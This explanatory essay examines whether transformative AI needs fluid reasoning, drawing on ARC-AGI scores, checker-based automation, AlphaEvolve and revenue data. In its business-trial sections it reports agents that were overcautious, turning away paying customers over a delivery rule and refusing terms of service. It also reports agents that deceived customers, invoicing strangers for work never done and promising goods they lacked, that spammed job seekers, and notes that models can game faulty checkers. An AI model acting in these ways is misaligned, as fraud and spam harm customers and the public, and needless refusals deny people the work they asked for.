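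What counts as "little evidence" also depends on how many learners share their experience. A clerk may see a certain kind of claim once in a career, while 100,000 copies of a model doing the same job would see it about 100,000 times over the same period. If the developer can pool the copies' experience, as Patel expects in the long run, a claim that is rare for a person becomes common for the model. Greenblatt thinks AI will make up for its inefficient learning partly in this way, and will probably automate AI research completely before it matches the best people at learning on the job from few examples. The premise still holds where pooling helps little or not at all. Pooling doesn't help on the first day of a new tax, because the rule is new to every copy, and it does little for Patel's video clips, because only one employer has his taste.

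Forecasters disagree about how long the obstacle will last. In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level learning might take another five to ten years and would arrive gradually. A commenter on the June essay, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, expected it by the end of 2028 because AI systems that write code would by then be speeding up the research. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover a method that people have sought for most of a century. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical about many of these points. If the commenter is right, AI could transform at least AI research before it learned as people do, and that ability would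 result from the change rather than be required for it.

### Abstract puzzles test the ability in a pure form

Chollet kept knowledge out of the puzzles so that a system could not score well just by training on more data. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The foundation also checks that the games differ from one another. Two games are probably too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions joined together.

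The foundation presented these games as closer to real tasks than the grids had been. ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), linked them to the gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. The accompanying paper named four components of this ability. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which a manager asks an employee to find out why deliveries are late.

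| Component | The foundation's account | The employee's work |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The world rarely hands over information, so an agent must act to get it. | Visits the warehouse and questions the drivers |
| Modelling | An agent turns observations into a model that predicts what will happen. | Suspects the loading rota and predicts which days will run late |
| Goal-setting | An agent works out, without instructions, which outcomes to aim for. | Very little, because the manager has already set the goal |
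| Planning and execution | An agent maps a path to the goal and corrects its course. | Changes the rota, watches the results and adjusts |

The match is plausible, but the foundation mostly asserts it. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies exploration with a remark about real-world environments, carries modelling over from the earlier puzzles, and calls goal-setting a cornerstone of autonomy. It cites no study of what people do at work and does not compare scores on the games with performance in any job. The four components are a reasonable analysis of what any agent has to do in an unfamiliar environment, but they don't show how often paid work puts anyone in one.

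Goal-setting resembles ordinary work least, since most employees know roughly what their employer wants. In the paper, it involves an agent's "own intrinsic drive", although the foundation's prompt told the models that their goal was to win. By September 2026, ARC Prize was describing goal-setting more narrowly, as identifying target states when rewards are sparse. That is closer to ordinary work, where people may wait months to learn whether they have succeeded.

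The foundation's one argument from experience is that the earlier puzzles predicted and tracked the arrival of reasoning models and then coding agents. Scores on these puzzles did rise between late 2024 and late 2025, as coding tools were gaining paying customers. This is some evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be a new training method that improved both puzzle-solving and coding without either depending on the other.

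Chollet's own case for the games is that they require the ingredients of human intelligence in miniature, as he said in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, a Fast Company Middle East interview from the week of the launch. The games have few controls and simple mechanics, and they take five or ten minutes to learn, whereas a person learns for decades. He warned that even a near-perfect score would therefore not amount to human-level intelligence. The small scale also makes failure look more serious, because an AI that cannot learn a toy world in ten minutes seems unlikely to learn how a hospital works in a year.

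That inference would be sound if the games were just an easier version of the hospital, but they also take away the knowledge and help that a newcomer to a hospital would rely on. A nurse faced with an unfamiliar infusion pump knows what pumps are for and can read the manual or ask a colleague. Chollet said in the same interview that models have more knowledge than people but are poor at recombining it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models, unlike people, reason well only in domains they know. If both statements are right, removing knowledge handicaps a model much more than a person, and a model's failure on the puzzles will understate what it can do in a field it knows well. The puzzles would then be a fair guide mainly to work for which nobody has much relevant knowledge.

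The official test also excludes help that an employer could provide. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to new domains and kept them out of its official scores, though it called them economically valuable. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of general intelligence, but AI's economic effects depend largely on whether firms can afford to build a suitable harness for each kind of work.

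The argument for necessity relies on low scores, so it would be weakened by systems that have the ability but fail the test anyway. The wide gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores under the two harnesses suggests that a test's conditions can hide a good deal of ability. Other problems cast doubt on high scores, which the argument doesn't rely on. Chollet conceded to Patel in 2024 that the benchmark might have flaws and that someone might beat it by brute force, and the foundation suspects that models have trained on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet and his colleagues, also describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that trains from scratch on each puzzle and still solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

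### Which premise matters most

The argument depends most on the premise that valuable work keeps presenting situations no training covered. The claim that the puzzles are a pure test is easier to attack, but anyone who gives it up can still argue that transformative AI must handle novelty and look for a better test. Chollet has left room for this. When Patel asked him in 2024 what would change his mind about language models, he wanted a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new to it, rather than a particular puzzle score. In a talk the following year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) was still calling for new benchmarks to measure how well AI can do this.

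The premise about work has no comparable substitute. If training, pooled experience and a few human specialists can together cover nearly all valuable work, machines can transform the economy without inferring new rules, however well the puzzles test that ability. Chollet, Patel and Sutskever all assume that these cannot cover enough, but none of them has measured how much work would be left over. The closest to an estimate is Patel's guess of less than 25%, which is about white-collar jobs and the models of mid-2025.

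## How much can be automated without handling novelty

The ARC Prize Foundation itself has described a large class of work that AI can automate with little ability to handle novelty. In its December 2025 review of the year's competition, it wrote that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can reliably automate a task if they already know enough about the field and the task gives feedback that shows whether a result is right. *ARC-AGI-3* sets the same conditions, except that the feedback must include an exact measure of correctness. It calls fields with such a measure "verifiable domains".

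The foundation presents these conditions as sufficient for automation, so a task that fails one of them might still be automated another way. If tasks that meet both conditions make up a large enough share of valuable work, the ability claim is false, because machines could transform the economy while people handled anything new.

### The loop of proposing, checking and revising

When the two conditions are met, a system can complete the work through what the foundation calls a refinement loop. A model proposes a solution, a checker tests it, and the model revises it based on the result until a solution passes. Two entries in the 2025 competition, by J. Berman and E. Pang, applied this loop to the grid puzzles. Their systems generated many candidate rules, Berman's in ordinary language and Pang's as Python programs, and refined them until one reproduced all the solved examples.

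A model's knowledge of the field determines how often its proposals are right. Suppose that one proposal in ten is right and that the checker makes no mistakes. Even if the model learns nothing from its failures, it has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 99% chance within 44. A model that knew almost nothing about the field might be right once in a billion attempts, which would take too long. A good checker also shows where a proposal went wrong, so the model can improve its odds further by revising.

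The reliability of the accepted work depends on the checker. Suppose a checker passes every correct proposal and 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are correct, it accepts those 100 and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted work is wrong. Generating more proposals doesn't reduce that share. On a harder task, where only one proposal in 100 is correct, the share rises to about 83%. A slightly unreliable checker therefore causes the most trouble on the hardest tasks, which is a good reason to insist on exact feedback.

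Repeated attempts also cost money. The foundation tested a loop that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 per task. This result is hard to classify as handling novelty or doing without it, because each puzzle's rule is new but the loop can check its attempts against the solved examples. When such a check exists, a loop can make up for some lack of fluid reasoning.

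### Software proofs and rebuilt games

Mathematical proof is close to an ideal case, because a small, trustworthy program can check every step. In *Prediction* (2025), a forecast about software, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that a model that writes nonsense does no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a proof of the theorem that was verified by such a checker.

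The same method can show that software is free of certain faults. Formal verification means proving that a program behaves as specified on every permitted input. It used to take experts years, and verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

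The work began with fuzz tests that programmers had already written. A fuzz test feeds a library a stream of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected outcome of each test as the mathematical property that, on any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof-checking program Rocq accepted or rejected it. The project covered 239 tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to the Russian-language OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации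 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

No person could read 180 million lines of proof, but an exact checker can verify them. People still have to read the property being proved, which has considerable limits. It concerns a simplified model of one type of processor running one thread at a time, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of bug. Claude also failed to prove the property for some of the programs.

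Hobbyists have used AI in a similar way to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. These games are sold as machine instructions, which are very hard for people to read or change. Decompilation means writing readable source code that does the same thing. The website decomp.dev, founded in 2024, tracked projects that attempt "matching" decompilation, in which the new code has to compile into exactly the original instructions. Matching decompilation suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original. An agent can rewrite one function, compile it, see which instructions differ and try again.

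Volunteer teams used to need years to decompile a game. The work had been "brutally difficult", according to a quote in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), and AI now does it with ease. In October, decomp.dev, a site that tracks decompilations, announced that it was closing its public index. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that its founder blamed abusive uses of the projects, including with AI, for breaking the community. Decompiled code can also match the original game exactly and still be full of meaningless names, although people wanted the source code largely to understand and improve the games.

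Both projects show how much work can be automated when a good checker is available. They are weaker evidence that fluid reasoning is unnecessary, because the leading models of autumn 2026 could also solve most abstract puzzles. A system with no general reasoning would be a better test.

### Specialised services and AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is such a system. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could. DeepMind and its partners later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had worked out in half a century. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024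 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold could not attempt a coloured-grid puzzle, but it succeeded at predicting protein shapes because its field met both of the foundation's conditions unusually well. Laboratories had already determined well over 100,000 shapes, which gave it plenty to learn from, and researchers can see exactly how far off a prediction is by comparing it with a newly measured shape. It handles new proteins, but the task is always the same, and its accuracy drops for proteins with few known relatives.

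In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a growing collection of AI services could eventually cover any task people wanted done. Each service would do a defined job, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or testing software. Many writers had instead pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself. In Drexler's account, the services could also speed up AI research by taking over more and more of its steps, without any single system rewriting itself.

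Drexler's collection of services includes one that develops new services, so when an unfamiliar kind of task comes up, some part of the collection has to produce a system that can do it. His argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks that each useful AI must have fluid reasoning. It does not refute the whole-system claim, and if the entire collection counts as one AI, it does not refute the ability claim either.

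A collection without that service would be more like a set of AlphaFolds, each excellent at one thing. AlphaFold changed structural biology, but new drugs still take many years to reach patients. Finding a protein's shape is one of many steps in developing a drug, and knowing the shape doesn't make trials in people faster. How much narrow systems can do for a whole economy depends largely on how much the steps they can't do slow down the rest.

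### A growth calculation

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. The following calculation is an illustration, with invented numbers and an elasticity of one half, which means that extra effort on one task is a poor replacement for effort on another. An economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one for each task. If x is the effort that goes into a task, the economy's output is:

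output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/x over all tasks)

At first x is 1 for every task, so output is 1. Then machines take over 90 of the 100 tasks and can supply unlimited effort, so 1/x falls to zero for each. If the workers they replace do nothing else, x stays at 1 for the other ten tasks, the average of 1/x is 10/100, or 0.1, and output is 10. If all 100 workers instead share those ten tasks, x rises to 10 for each, the average falls to 0.01, and output is 100.

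| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Income per person worldwide has risen more than tenfold since 1820, by the usual historical estimates. Automating 90% of tasks could therefore match the industrial revolution in size even if the machines never dealt with anything new, but automating half would fall well short. On these assumptions, the ability claim depends on whether machines can do closer to 50% or 90% of work from knowledge and checks.

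The result depends on the assumptions. If machines could supply only ten times the old effort to each of the 90 tasks, output would rise about fivefold if workers stayed in their old tasks and tenfold if they moved to the remaining ones. If no task could make up for another, so that the scarcest one set the limit, unlimited automation of 90% of tasks would leave output unchanged until workers moved, and then raise it tenfold. Moving may also be difficult, because the remaining tasks would be the hardest to specify, and a person who has spent 20 years processing routine claims may not be good at them.

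In every version, automation raises output only once. After machines have made 90 tasks effectively free, making machines better at them adds nothing, because the ten human tasks limit output. Output can then grow only as fast as people get better at those ten tasks or more people do them, unless machines take over some of the ten.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the general case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They drew on the economist William Baumol's earlier observation that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones come to dominate it. In their model, automation can sustain steady growth if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. In the illustration, if workers move to the remaining tasks, output quadruples each time the share of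 those tasks halves. At that rate, growth of 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent world rate, would require machines to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year.

Those tasks remain because models lack the knowledge to do them or computers cannot check the results. Somebody has to work out how to automate each one, by collecting data, designing a checker or finding another method. An economy could thus make one very large jump with machines that handle no novelty, but continued rapid growth would require people or machines to solve new problems at a steady rate. This favours the whole-system claim, but it favours the ability claim only if people solve new problems too slowly to sustain that growth.

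Aghion and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to research. If machines can do every step of producing new ideas, growth may accelerate without any obvious limit, but one essential step that resists automation can hold back all the others. Later economists have disagreed about how much such steps will limit growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a similar model to American data and found that growth speeds up, but slowly, because output depends on the tasks that people still do. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) instead assumes that AI can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. In his model, the economy automates all of that work, and growth then follows the supply of computing power. The results differ largely because the papers make different assumptions about the last tasks, which is close to what the necessity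 claim is about.

### What checkers cost, and what they miss

How far the economy can get towards 90% depends on how many tasks can have a checker at a reasonable price. ARC Prize thinks many, perhaps most, potentially automatable problems cost more to automate today than society will pay. It expects more of them to become affordable as costs fall. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will invest first where data, computing power and labour are available and the return is positive. The proofs for software libraries fit this pattern, because the project could reuse fuzz tests that programmers had written for another purpose.

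Even when proofs are easy to produce, it is hard to decide what to prove if nobody has written down what counts as correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Anthropic's coding product gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts and got back 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and so has an interest in the matter. They accept that the method is excellent for finding bugs. But a checked proof shows only that a model of the code meets a stated specification, and either one may be wrong. In their experience, the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

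Even programming, the standard example of a verifiable domain, includes much work that has no ready automatic check. For example, an online shop's software might apply a discount twice. The program doesn't crash and every line does what its author wrote, so an automated tool detects no error. Programmers call this a logic bug, which means the software breaks a rule that people assumed but never wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Models can therefore be useful where no automatic check exists, although a person may still have to decide whether a suspected bug is real.

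Some checks exist but are slow. *ARC-AGI-3* describes drug discovery as highly automatable because it is mechanistic. A computer can quickly estimate whether a molecule will bind to a protein, but learning whether the molecule helps patients takes a trial lasting years. When each result takes that long, an automated loop can't make thousands of attempts. Developers can use the quick estimate instead, but it will pass some bad candidates, which affects the accepted work as described above.

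### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Running a new business combines most of these difficulties. Nobody can check a business plan automatically, customers respond slowly, and many of the rules are unwritten. In December 2026 the research company Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial in which three leading models each started five real businesses. The businesses offered things like calls from Santa Claus, funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, and all 15 lost money.

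In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and a way to take payments. The models chose what to sell, but they could not contact strangers to seek business, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. People were not supposed to help.

| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
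|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran, and asked for human help 21 times. It also applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 took in nearly $700 but spent more than that, mostly on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not have.

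The losses alone are weak evidence about ability, because many sound businesses lose money in their first three days, the trial had no human competitors, and each model ran only five businesses. The reported losses also exclude the cost of running the models. The errors are more informative. Turning away a willing customer to comply with a rule meant to protect customers misses the purpose of the rule, and in an established firm a manager would probably correct that mistake within the hour. Some of the other obstacles, such as terms of service, had more to do with permission than with reasoning.

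An earlier trial went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it never did, Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and another model had put itself to sleep for over 40 hours. The instruction measured success by the amount of money made, which does not distinguish earning from swindling. A faulty checker in a loop creates the same problem, because the model can satisfy it without doing what people wanted.

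Models do much better in a business whose rules stay the same. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs also installed a real AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office. In June 2026, after the machine had been running for a year, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted people could do much better. He has an interest in the machine's success, and one vending machine is a small business, but the contrast is what one would expect if models are good at running a settled business and bad at setting one up. The settled businesses also had a year rather than three days, and the extra time would help any operator, human or AI.

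The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar shortfall in office work. It gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored at least 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so that benchmark's games had not detected whatever held them back at Epoch.

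## Useful models that failed ARC-AGI-2

Most leading models of 2025 solved fewer than one in ten ARC-AGI-2 tasks, yet programmers, companies and researchers used them heavily. Their usefulness despite low scores is the main historical evidence against the claim that transformative AI requires abstract puzzle-solving.

### Five models and their scores

In May 2025, two months after ARC-AGI-2 appeared, ARC Prize reported that the top models scored below 5% on it. In its June results, reported in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, Claude Opus 4 ranked first with 8.6%, while xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored zero. ARC Prize interpreted these uniformly poor results as a sign that all the leading systems shared the same limitations.

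| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-2 | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Another achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 3.8% to 4.9% | 63.8% | Solved five of six Olympiad problems with the help of a checking loop |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 6.5% | 69.1% | Found an unknown security flaw in the Linux kernel |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 5.9% | 72.7% | Became the model behind GitHub's coding agent |
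| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 8.6% | 72.5% | Worked alone for seven hours on a programming job at Rakuten |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 9.9% | 74.9% | Solved 11 of 12 problems from a world programming final |

The puzzle scores for the first four models come from ARC Prize's June results. AI Stats lists the higher figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is for a later version with a larger reasoning budget. GPT-5's score comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, which gives Grok 4 about 16%, the best result of that summer. The Decoder added that this did not necessarily make Grok 4 the better model overall.

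SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed. Each developer ran the benchmark with its own harness, so differences of a few points between models mean little. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in early 2026, after finding faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on some of the solutions. Even allowing generously for these flaws, models that failed over 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles could fix a large share of ordinary software bugs.

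This fits Chollet's view of skill, since programming offers abundant training material and automatic tests. The achievements in the last column also involved more human help than the table shows. The security researcher Sean Heelan, for example, ran o3 over the same kernel code many times and had to sort real flaws from false reports. The seven-hour figure comes from Rakuten, a customer whose account Anthropic published when it launched the model.

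Much everyday use involved models that did even worse on the puzzles. ARC Prize's June article noted that AI use at Zapier, a company that links business software, was growing exponentially because of plain language models, not reasoning models. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the two that scored zero, are plain language models. In December, ARC Prize cited an OpenAI figure that only about 10% of ChatGPT's free users had ever tried its "thinking" mode.

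### AlphaEvolve

All of those uses could be familiar work done faster. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is harder to reconcile with the necessity claim because it produced new knowledge. It combines two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, with a program that scores their ideas (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Both models were older than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no leading model had then reached 5% on ARC-AGI-2, so either would almost certainly have failed the puzzles on its own.

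A person first supplies a program that runs, marks the lines that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program, the evaluator, which scores any candidate. The starting program can be almost empty. *Agentic System for Harder Problems* gives the example of a sorting function that returns the number 2 whatever list it receives, with an evaluator that compares its output with the correctly sorted list. The search then repeats four steps:

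1. The software draws a program from a database, adds some other good ones with their scores, and puts them all into a prompt.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the program. Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while Pro supplies fewer and better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

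The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes valuable when combined with another. FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions of model outputs to evolve functions of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands and could evolve programs of several hundred lines.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for answers, rather than looking for the answers directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best answer found so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model takes a lot of compute to run, but the searches it designs take little, so ordinary computers can run them on a large scale.

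AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

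That was the first improvement in 56 years, with some qualifications. The method relies on complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work on the blocks of a larger matrix. An earlier Google system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. Because the new method works on blocks, its advantage grows with the size of the matrix. For two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, applying it at five levels of blocks takes about 10% fewer multiplications than applying Strassen's method at the same levels, although a computer's speed also depends on many other things.

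AlphaEvolve reached this result by making 15 successive changes to a standard optimisation program. It also improved the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. Novikov and colleagues then tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them for AlphaEvolve.

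Google also applied the system to its own computing:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| Splitting up large matrix multiplications in training | This step ran 23% faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1% |
| A core calculation in running language models | 32% faster in the configuration tested |
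| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits, which other design tools also caught later |

The first result is the best supported, because Google's engineers evolved the scheduling rule in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, deployed it everywhere and then measured the saving. The matrix work replaced several months of specialist engineering with days of automated experiments. These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they are the kind of efficiency gains that good engineers produce, and all of them are far from transformative.

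AlphaEvolve could do things that its language models could not do alone. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. Results on the matrix and sphere problems became much worse when the models were given the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes. Results on the matrix problem also got worse when the system used only a small language model. Better models therefore helped, but so did the memory of past attempts and the evaluator, neither of which would affect the score of a model tested alone on the puzzles.

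People who accept the ability claim can reply that the loop supplied what the models lacked. ARC Prize suggested something similar in June 2025. It described AlphaEvolve as a mixture of deep learning, the method behind language models, and program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets given requirements. It argued that program synthesis can generalise to new situations from only a few examples, and that the most promising ideas for reaching AGI combine the two methods. Loops also raise puzzle scores, as Poetiq's did, so AlphaEvolve might have done much better on the grids than Gemini 2.0. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence against judging a system by the puzzle score of the model inside it, but weaker evidence that a system can discover things without any fluid reasoning.

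Google has since used AlphaEvolve much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut one type of error in reading DNA by 30% and made delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than a logistics company's previous best. By then Google had Gemini models that did far better on ARC-AGI-2, so these later successes are weaker evidence of what models that are poor at abstract puzzles can do.

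### Which models won the 2025 contests

ARC Prize's main evidence of AI progress in 2025 included a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and a perfect score at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. The winning systems were mostly not the models in the table above, so these results only partly support the claim people sometimes use them to make, that models which fail abstract puzzles can outperform nearly everyone at hard reasoning.

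At the IMO in July, two AI systems each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. The contest's graders marked the work of an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, and former medallists marked the work of an experimental OpenAI model for the company. Neither system was publicly available at the time or had a known ARC-AGI-2 score. They might have been much better at the puzzles than the models on sale, so their medals don't show that a model that is poor at the puzzles can win a medal.

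Gemini 2.5 Pro is a cleaner example because it is publicly available and its ARC-AGI-2 score is known to be below 5%. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a loop in which the model wrote a proof, looked for errors in it under separate instructions, and revised it until it passed several checks. With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved five of the six problems, though the official graders did not mark its proofs. Without the loop, it earned only about 32% of the points, even when the best of 32 attempts was chosen. As with AlphaEvolve, much of the ability came from the system built around the model, but here the model checked its own work, whereas AlphaEvolve relied on an exact test.

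At the ICPC finals in September, OpenAI used GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model to solve all 12 problems. GPT-5, which scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, solved 11, as many as the best human team, and the experimental model solved the hardest. However, the experimental model, which may be stronger than GPT-5, also chose which of the two models' solutions to submit. An advanced, unreleased version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

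Every problem in these contests was new, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. But Olympiad and programming problems resemble decades of published problems with solutions, and Sutskever's student who practised for 10,000 hours would do well at them too. Together with the puzzle scores, the results suggest that models could handle considerable novelty in fields well covered by their training data, but little in a deliberately unfamiliar format.

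### Revenue before and after the scores rose

Revenue measures usefulness more broadly than contest results do. Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when its customers mostly used models with single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

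Both sides can use these figures. A business with $1.4 billion in quarterly sales sells something that customers want, which is evidence that AI can be useful without good puzzle scores. But most of the revenue came after the scores had risen. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Kitson's *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (2026) reports that the third quarter brought in more than the whole first half, when revenue was $16.3 billion.

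The next table compares Anthropic's quarterly revenue with the puzzle score of its best model at the start of each quarter. The revenue figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are estimates, calculated from the growth rates of about 144% and 47% reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Best model at the start | ARC-AGI-2 |
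|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| April to June 2026 | about $11.6 billion | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |

Anthropic's revenue grew about as fast, proportionally, before its models could solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as it did while they were learning to. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its annualized revenue had risen from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in the first eight months of that year. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue multiplied by 12, which is equivalent to a little over fivefold every eight months. These growth rates make it less convincing to argue, in defense of the necessity claim, that customers came because the models had gained fluid reasoning.

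Still, a company usually finds it harder to multiply its sales as it grows, so Anthropic may have needed models that reasoned better to keep up the pace. Over the same months, the models also became better at programming and could work alone for longer, and the company had more computing power to sell. Revenue figures from one company can't separate these causes. They also don't show that the business is profitable. According to Nolan, Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts.

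### METR's trials with experienced developers

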